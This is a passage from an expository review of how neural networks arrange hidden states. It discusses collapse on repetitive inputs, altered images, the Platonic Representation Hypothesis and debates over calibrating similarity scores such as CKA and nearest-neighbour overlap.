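The example with zeros and ones satisfies both theorems, because the two states differ by almost exactly 1/*n*, which is never zero but shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that no distance is exactly zero for inputs up to a fixed maximum length, while Barbero and colleagues prove that certain distances tend to zero as the length grows. Both results hold in exact arithmetic, but real computers have limited precision, so they round a small enough difference to zero.

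The measurements are compatible too, because they used different prompts. A random sample of web text is very unlikely to contain both a row of 50 ones and a row of 51. In a more targeted search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs. But the prompts in each pair ended in different tokens, and the collapse theorem applies only to prompts that end in the same token. A stable margin on ordinary text therefore isn't evidence against collapse on repetitive text.

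Two different states will also produce nearly the same output if they lie in one of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues described.

### From constructed inputs to ordinary ones

One pair of unrelated images with matching states refutes the claim that nearby states always have similar meanings. The claim that they usually do concerns the inputs a network normally receives, which don't include altered images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that the necessary noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. For example, in the weighted sum with 150,528 inputs, the designed change is 388 times as effective as typical random noise, while the chance that random noise is even ten times as effective as usual is below one in 10²¹. Altered images therefore don't invalidate the correlations between hidden states and human judgements,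 but those correlations can't be relied on when someone has a reason to choose the input, as with a photograph meant to fool a search engine.

People also make mistakes on unusual inputs. Wiyatno and colleagues compare altered images to optical illusions and cite evidence that some altered images fool people who see them only briefly. Few would conclude from illusions that human vision doesn't represent objects.

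Unlike inputs found by gradient search, repetitive prompts occur in real documents, as long numbers, rows of dashes and columns of identical entries. Collapse could therefore affect ordinary use, but only where the answer depends on exactly how many times something repeats. The pentagon example of superposition also had matching states for unrelated concepts without an attacker, though only for combinations that rarely occur.

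In natural photographs, the faint patterns that a network responds to nearly always occur together with the objects that people see. A study that correlates hidden states with human ratings therefore can't show which of the two determines the distances between states. Images altered to separate them show that in ordinary networks, the hidden state mostly follows the faint patterns. Two photographs of dogs may thus have nearby states partly because they share faint patterns that a person comparing them wouldn't mention.

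## Whether different networks agree on what is near what

Two networks can give nearly identical outputs and still arrange their hidden states differently, as Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers did. In practice, though, separately trained networks often have quite similar hidden states. Some researchers conclude from this that distances between states reflect the world and depend little on the chance details of one network's training.

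### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their data, objectives or kinds of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same reality, and more capable models recover more of that reality.

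The first measurement compared 78 image models. The models that did well on more tasks from a standard set also agreed more with one another about which photographs were neighbours.

The second compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The score was the overlap between a picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models.

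The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the networks.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the best solution, the dot product of the states for *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

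log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm of that ratio is log 8, or about 2.1. The ratio is the same for pictures and for descriptions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions end up with the same dot products. But real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

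### A fair zero point for similarity scores

Larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, the width of the layers and the number of layers searched.

Width matters most for scores such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA first subtracts each network's average state from its states, then tabulates the dot products between all pairs of states, including each state with itself. The score is the cosine between the two networks' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Random states in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so their table has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes any two such tables similar. For *n* inputs and two unrelated sets of random states with *d* units each, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024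 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 units and 0.8 for 4,096.

Trained networks have a lower chance level than this because a few directions account for much of their variance. Nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width.

The second cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Neighbouring layers are similar, which weakens the effect, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

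Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption, using the same shuffle for all layers. Search for the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times. Set a threshold *t* that about 95% of the scores, including the real one, don't exceed.
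4. The calibrated score is (score − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or 0 if the real score is below the threshold. A perfect score remains 1.

This can reverse a comparison, as in an invented example.

| Model | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Larger | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

They applied the method to 204 pairs of image and language models and the same 1,024 pictures. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. (Procrustes distance measures how closely one can rotate one set of states onto another. The team computed it for only some of the pairs.)

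| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the global scores therefore largely stop rising with capability, while the shared-neighbour scores still rise. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score, but a version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

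The correction may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the threshold for a search over layers depends mainly on the layers whose variance is spread over the most directions, even if the real match is in other layers. If that spread increases quickly as models grow, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for three sizes of LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia models. When the team fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA in any of the four model families. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity grows with model size.

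The trend in shared neighbours can also depend on clipping, since these studies clip extreme values in the hidden states before comparing them. Shi and colleagues found that in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, removing this step changed the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed. This result comes from one model family with only a few sizes, but calibration doesn't prevent this reversal.

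### Relations and distances at two scales

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close inputs and ignores the actual distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a two-by-two design that compares relations and distances at both local and global scales.

Nearest-neighbour overlap measured agreement on local relations. The measure for global relations used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or indirectly. Adding links from shortest to longest, and skipping any between inputs that are already connected, produces this tree. With 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

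To bring in distances, they kept the same links but gave each shared one a weight of

exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / *τ*),

where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances. A smaller *τ* demands closer agreement. The last two columns give the average calibrated score as a share of the score without weights.

| *τ* | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Local | Global |
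|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Both unweighted scores generally rose with model size after calibration, and their rank correlation across the 204 pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that relations converge both globally and locally, while distances converge much less at either scale. They found the same pattern with videos and their descriptions.

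A stricter *τ* lowers the scores by construction, so the fall in the table is weak evidence on its own. The middle row is compatible with typical differences of only about 10%, which many people would call close. The better evidence is that scores also rose less with model size as *τ* got smaller. The choice between local and global comparison mattered mainly at the strictest setting, *τ* = 0.0001, where 89.7% of pairs were still above chance locally but only 40.2% globally.

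The spanning tree is also a mostly local measure, largely repeating nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input isn't yet connected to anything when that link is considered. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by image and language models. The remaining links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but this overlap showed no clear trend with size. The evidence for growing global agreement is therefore weak.

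Two networks could also rank all distances identically but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model when two networks learn with different contrastive objectives (training that separates related pairs from random ones). Real image and language models don't fit this explanation. The best increasing function of the squared distances explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what rescaling and shifting them did, so the models rank the distances differently.

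### More inputs to choose from

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be a lorry because the set contains nothing more similar. Two models can then agree just because there are few alternatives. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions.

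| Comparison | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Image and language model, *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Image and language model, *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make. These neighbours don't match, even though both are sensible.

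As Shi and colleagues argue, some of the fall in overlap comes from the measure, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are a far narrower group than the ten nearest of 1,024. When *k* was always 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Even with the narrower group, two image models, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Image and language models therefore share broad groupings but differ on finer detail, which models of the same kind largely share.

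Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models. Newer models that scored better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched image models more closely. The trend partly continued on two measures of performance closer to text prediction.

### The case for broader convergence

Defenders of broader convergence have much more evidence than these scores. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists similarities between networks trained on different datasets, between those trained with and without labels, and between those trained on pictures and on text. It also cites theorems under which the best solutions to a training problem share a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the networks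 are converging to.

The most practical evidence comes from *stitching*, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network works, the later layers can use the other network's hidden states. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which a single linear map let a language model caption pictures from an image model's states. This is strong evidence that the two models encode much of the same information in linearly related ways. It is weaker evidence that they agree on distances, since a learned linear map can change which states are neighbours.

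Maiorca's central claim in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a doctoral thesis based on fourteen studies, is that independently trained networks share an underlying arrangement but express it in different coordinates. In one illustration, Maiorca trained the same digit-compressing network five times. Plotting each network's states along their own two main directions gave nearly the same picture every time, but using the first network's directions for all five gave a jumble.

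One method in the thesis, *relative representations*, replaces each input's coordinates with its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If the anchors are a cat and a lorry, for example, a new photograph might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with them. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the hidden states changes every unit but not these cosines. A later network trained on cosines from one early network can then accept them from another without further training. Related methods connected image models to text models, moved parts between game-playing networks and aligned brain scans of people who had seen the same images.

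These results are harder to dismiss as an effect of width, because the combined networks have to perform a task. But most of the methods need some matched examples, and sorting pictures into a few classes requires only coarse agreement. The results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

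### From agreement to meaning

Perfect agreement between networks would not show that neighbouring inputs have similar meanings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose two image models both place foxes photographed at dusk among the dogs. The neighbours match across the two models, but the hidden states could stand for either "dog" or "dog, or fox at dusk". The paper recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

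The networks may also agree because they learned from the same data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying how much training data two networks shared, from none to all of it. They used small image and language models, and CKA generally rose with the overlap. The paired networks had the same architecture, so differences in width or depth can't explain the rise.

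Li and colleagues also trained networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels. When one network learned to classify the shape and the other the digit, their hidden states were less similar than when both learned to classify shape, digit and colour together. Shared data alone therefore doesn't explain the similarity. However, the combined task had 800 possible labels, compared with 8 or 10 for the single tasks, so more detailed labels may have contributed to the effect.

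Networks that perform similarly can still have different hidden states. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the two small networks in each pair different training histories, then the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached matching accuracy, but their hidden states still differed and they disagreed on about 3% of predictions.

Image and language models trained separately don't share training files in the same way, but their data may still cover the same subjects, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and the web contains both. A convincing control would be to train large models on pictures and text from different places or periods, which none of these studies did.

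A third possibility is that the networks share only the easiest concepts, which account for most of the variance in the networks Lampinen and colleagues studied. One way to test this is to hold those concepts fixed, as Koepke and colleagues did by comparing image and language models on photographs within a single class, such as one breed of dog, using long captions written for each photograph. If the models shared only the classes, their similarities within a class should be unrelated. But the correlation between an image model's similarities and a language model's was 77% to 85% as high as the correlation between two image models'. So the models share some finer detail, at least when the captions describe it.

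Another result from the same study supports the easy-concept explanation. When the team kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the correlation between the models' similarities over all the photographs was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 with all directions included, although each kind of model encoded the remaining detail consistently. So easy concepts account for much, but not all, of the agreement.

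Changing the captions while keeping the models fixed is a more direct test of whether content matters. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between language models and image models, which shared training data alone wouldn't explain. Koepke and colleagues also found an increase, but it stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when the overlap was still well below that between models of the same kind.

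Comparisons with people are rarer. Huh and colleagues derived arrangements of colours from pictures, from text and from human perception, and found that all three were roughly the same. Schiekiera and colleagues instead compared models' hidden states with the same models' word choices. The hidden states matched those choices less well than they matched other models' hidden states, so models can share structure that their answers don't clearly reflect.

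Under the idealised theory of Huh and colleagues, things that occur together would be near each other. Every network could then agree that a dog is close to a leash, even though the two don't mean similar things. A simple control would be to have people rate how alike the items are in pairs that are neighbours in both networks and in pairs that are neighbours in only one. If agreement tracks meaning, people should rate the shared pairs as more alike. The studies of image and language models described above didn't include this comparison.
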